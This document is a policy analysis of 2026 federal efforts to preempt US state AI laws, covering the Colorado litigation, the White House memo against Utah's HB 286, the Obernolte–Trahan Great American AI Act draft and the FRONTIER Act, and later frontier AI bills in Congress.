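The Justice Department formed its task force on January 9, 2026, one day early. Every agency with a March 11 deadline missed it, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026). As of June 22, Commerce had published neither its list of onerous laws nor the BEAD notice, and the FCC's deadline period could not begin until the list appeared. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of the year's federal moves, also mentions no Commerce list.

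The FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced the Act.

The task force's only reported court case up to June was also in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the Act, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The same day, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. Governor Polis signed the replacement on May 14, before any judge had ruled on the constitutional claims. WLF counts this as the task force's first win.

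It was a win in practice, but it set no precedent, and the order may not have been decisive, since Polis had long criticized the Act and the legislature had already postponed it. Bullock had predicted that a federal attack on this law would meet little resistance in Colorado, and noted that companies could bring such suits themselves. Carson's prediction of a brick wall remained untested. The administration had not lost in court, but by late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling on whether a state AI law was valid.

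The order's threat to withhold money, which Bullock had considered its most powerful part, had not been carried out by the summer. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June 14 carried by ABC News, reported no sign that the White House had withheld funds over a state's AI law. It also reported no sign of court action, but it overlooked the Colorado case.

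### Pressure on state lawmakers

State legislators as a group were not deterred. They introduced more AI bills in 2026, including some from Republicans, than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom the AP quoted. Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously for a frontier safety bill that went further than SB 53 by requiring independent audits. Encode says it helped pass the law and appeared beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed it. New York also completed its RAISE Act after Trump's order. This record, which Encode helped create, counts heavily against Billen's prediction of a "huge" chilling effect. However, a count of bills leaves out any that legislators decided not to propose. The AP found legislators moving from broad laws to narrower ones, but it connected the change with governors who had found the earlier bills too onerous.

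Billen's prediction fits Utah much better. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced HB 286, which would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill also included whistleblower protections and civil penalties for noncompliance. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the Republican leader of the state senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

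HB 286 had won unanimous support in committee, but it stalled after the memo arrived. PYMNTS reported that the memo "had its intended effect", and News From The States also credited the White House with blocking the bill, while other Utah measures on chatbots and deepfakes advanced. Parents campaigning for HB 286 complained that the White House had offered no specific objection. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them, according to KUER (2026).

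The administration used none of the methods in its order. It filed no lawsuit, and the memo did not mention broadband money. Telling legislators of the president's own party that it was displeased seems to have been enough. This is close to what Billen meant by a fear of direct attack and to what Bullock expected of conservative states.

Utah's HB 286 also tested Sacks' promise on child safety. Mintz (2026), a law firm's review, noted that the administration had opposed the bill even though its supporters presented it as a child safety measure. The White House could reply that the bill was mainly a transparency law for frontier developers with a child-protection plan attached. Bullock had warned in December that states could recast many of the laws the White House most disliked as child safety laws. But the memo called the bill "unfixable" and didn't offer to accept the child-protection part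 alone. On this evidence, the Center for American Progress was at least partly right to distrust the exception.

On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, citing the order's exceptions, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The White House could not realistically send a memo about every bill, and the task force could challenge only one law at a time. On March 20, the administration published the legislative framework the order had called for, which asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

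## The 2026 House draft and Billen's appeal to Representative Trahan

Turning the White House's March 2026 framework into law required a bill with Democratic votes. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on preemption and finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan wrote that her motive was Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, an AI model with unprecedented hacking ability. She accepted a broad ban on state laws about AI development, and Obernolte accepted federal duties for the largest developers.

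They released their draft on June 4. Billen had urged Trahan not to sign on to the bill at least three weeks earlier, when nobody outside the talks could read it.

### Billen's statement in May

Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress, Public Citizen, Design It For Us and a local chapter of Indivisible launched a petition to Trahan on a Thursday in May, no later than May 14. They asked her not to cosponsor "legislation banning state AI laws" and said more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters had already signed. The negotiators had published no text. According to a coalition letter from Tech Oversight (2026), Politico reported on May 15 that the talks covered blocking some state AI laws, including ones in California and New York.

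In *Voters Warn Trahan*, Encode's release about the petition, Billen began by citing the public's "overwhelming support for stronger guardrails" on AI. He named no survey, though the YouGov poll on the defense bill had found that most Americans opposed preemption. But someone who wants guardrails could also favor a federal law that provides them, and Trahan was trying to negotiate one.

He then called Massachusetts "a national leader in addressing AI-related risks". This was generous, since Encode Justice Massachusetts, a state group using Encode's former name, had written in an undated paper that the state was "starkly behind its peer states" on AI legislation. The state may have caught up somewhat since. Sen. Mike Moore's office says in a release, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, that Massachusetts enacted a law similar to the TAKE IT DOWN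 Act almost a year before Congress did, but it describes bills on health insurance decisions, employee evaluation and election disinformation as still under consideration.

Billen mainly warned that freezing the state's efforts would "roll back the hard-won protections" its lawmakers had established, leaving children, families and workers more exposed. He had not seen the bill's wording, which would determine whether it froze new laws or removed old ones.

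As in 2025, he defended existing state protections and set public safety against "corporate interests". He did not discuss what federal rules might replace the state ones, although the talks were largely about that. In the same release, Public Citizen's co-president, Rob Weissman, said that large technology companies would love "modest federal rules" that would soon become outdated and end states' ability to respond quickly to new harms. Weissman's argument was better suited to the bill that followed because it took into account the possibility of a federal replacement.

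### What each side got in the June draft

The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, which its sponsors circulated for comment before introducing a bill. Its main safety duties fell on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes them:

- They would publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
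- They would report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger.
- They would hire auditors, licensed by CAISI, to check their compliance and judge whether their safety measures were adequate.
- They could face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

In exchange, *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would not have let any state "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. News reports called this a freeze, but the ban on continuing or enforcing such laws would also have suspended existing ones, so Billen's term "roll back" was accurate.

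The ban and the audit program would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. This deadline weakens one of Billen's 2025 arguments, that large companies want preemption because they can then stall Congress. Under the June draft, the states would have regained their power if Congress had stalled.

### The line between development and use

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before making it available, including setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happened from release onwards. There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line at release. A Lawfare article from the time of California's SB 1047, an earlier frontier safety bill, argued that Congress should preempt state rules on model development because one state's rules are likely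 to affect development nationwide. A state rule on how a local hospital uses AI has much less effect elsewhere.

Trahan's office listed some of the affected laws in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and Bullock assessed others.

| State law | What it covers | Likely result under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | Safety plans and incident reports by frontier developers | Falls, with similar federal duties in its place |
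| California's AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Falls |
| California's SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated media | Falls in part |
| Texas' TRAIGA | Among other things, developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly falls, according to Bullock |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement law | Disclosure and record-keeping | Almost certainly falls, according to Bullock |
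| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Child safety on chatbots | Disputed |
| General laws on civil rights, privacy and product liability | All businesses | Survives |

The disputed cases depend on the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice rather than at its stated subject. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pork. The ban applied to sales, but in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do.

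Idaho's chatbot law could fail in the same way. It applies to companies that operate chatbots, so it appears to regulate use. But if an operator can keep a chatbot from harming children only by retraining the model, a court might conclude that Idaho is regulating development. The June text had no child safety exception to guarantee that states could still protect children, though Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it preserved their ability to do so.

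Massachusetts had less to lose than California and Texas, so Billen's warning about lost protections fit those states better than the one he was defending. Tech Oversight's letter said preemption could threaten the Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge porn, but that law punishes people for what they do with images, not developers for how they train models. The bills on health insurance and employee evaluation also concerned uses of AI.

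### Whether federal rules would replace the state ones

Encode's most persuasive objection in 2025 was that no federal protections would replace the state ones that were lost. For frontier safety laws, that objection mostly does not hold against the June draft. Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency rules copied SB 53 almost word for word, and that the federal version would be stronger in places. For example, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety plan, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for such plans.

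The objection still holds for the loss of AB 2013, the California law that requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office defended preempting that law as relief for startups and open-source developers, and said transparency reporting should concentrate on frontier companies. But the reports the draft required from those companies covered matters such as a model's intended use and risks, not the contents of its training data. The draft also replaced a legal duty on watermarks with voluntary federal standards.

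Whistleblowers could also have lost protection if the draft overrode SB 53's whistleblower provisions along with the rest of the law. The draft covered only employees who reported a violation of federal law, whereas SB 53 also protects those who report a catastrophic risk when no one has broken the law. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix this and another gap that Bullock identified, which was that the draft did not clearly require a developer to act when auditors found its safety measures inadequate.

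State enforcement would be less independent of the federal government than the sponsors suggested. Trahan's office said that letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules meant the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". Under the audit section, a state could sue on its own, but its lawsuit would pause whenever the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

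### A floor or a ceiling

The sponsors argued that one national standard would protect the public better and cost companies less. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Houchin warning that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make the United States fall behind China. Trahan stressed "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems". Her office compared the shared enforcement to the Clean Air Act, but that law generally lets states set stricter limits on pollution from factories and power plants, while the draft would have barred them from setting stricter rules on AI development.

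Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation made this objection on the day of the release. In MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, he said the draft turned the floor that states had built "into a federal ceiling". On June 17, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local Indivisible chapters added to the pressure on Trahan at home by asking her to reconsider preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

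Bullock agreed with much of the sponsors' case but opposed the draft. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, mainly because only the federal government has the expertise and resources to supervise complex audits. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. But he judged the draft "net-negative" as written because it would also block laws that states had not yet passed. He expected that as AI became more capable, states would enact rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026, while Congress might leave its 2026 rules unchanged.

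A supporter could answer that three years is a short wait for a working federal regulator, but the sponsors' own appeals to urgency count against that. Getting a working regulator would also depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock's argument is the stronger one, and it gives a reason to oppose preemption even when the federal rules are good, which Billen's May statement did not.

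Industry groups also opposed the draft because it preempted too little, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Their complaint follows from the patchwork argument, since a startup that builds a hiring tool on another company's model would still have faced different state rules on the tool's use. But preempting those rules too would have brought back the broad ban that had already failed twice.

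### The narrower bill in July

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It limited preemption to transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also protected state laws on harms to minors and on the state's own use of AI, two exceptions promised in the December order. AB 2013 would probably have survived, because the new clause covered training disclosures only where they related to catastrophic risk. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law remained the intended targets.

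This was close to the one-to-one trade that Bullock had wanted, and he called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's response came from Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, rather than from Billen. Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better than GAAIA", using the initials of the June draft, and "very much a step in the right direction", but said that important issues remained. Both comments appear in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Encode's praise was not an endorsement, but it was a notable change of tone. In May, Encode had campaigned against any bill banning state AI laws, and this one still preempted SB 53, a law it had sponsored.

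The July bill had two weaknesses on preemption. First, it gave officials 180 days to write the rules for safety plans and auditors, but preemption did not depend on those rules being finished. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Second, the preemption clause had no expiry date. Billen's 2025 argument about stalling therefore applied again, since companies that liked the federal ceiling would only have had to keep Congress from changing it.

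### The bills of late 2026

The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena reported on September 17 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, this time without preempting stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer, describes it as one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would give the government power to block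 dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, so they would set a federal floor, in the terms of the June dispute. The article calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

A floor would also let state laws continue to apply during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, with its narrow ceiling on state laws, is the clearest preemption proposal still before Congress, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then take control of Congress. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three bills that leave stronger state laws alone, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.
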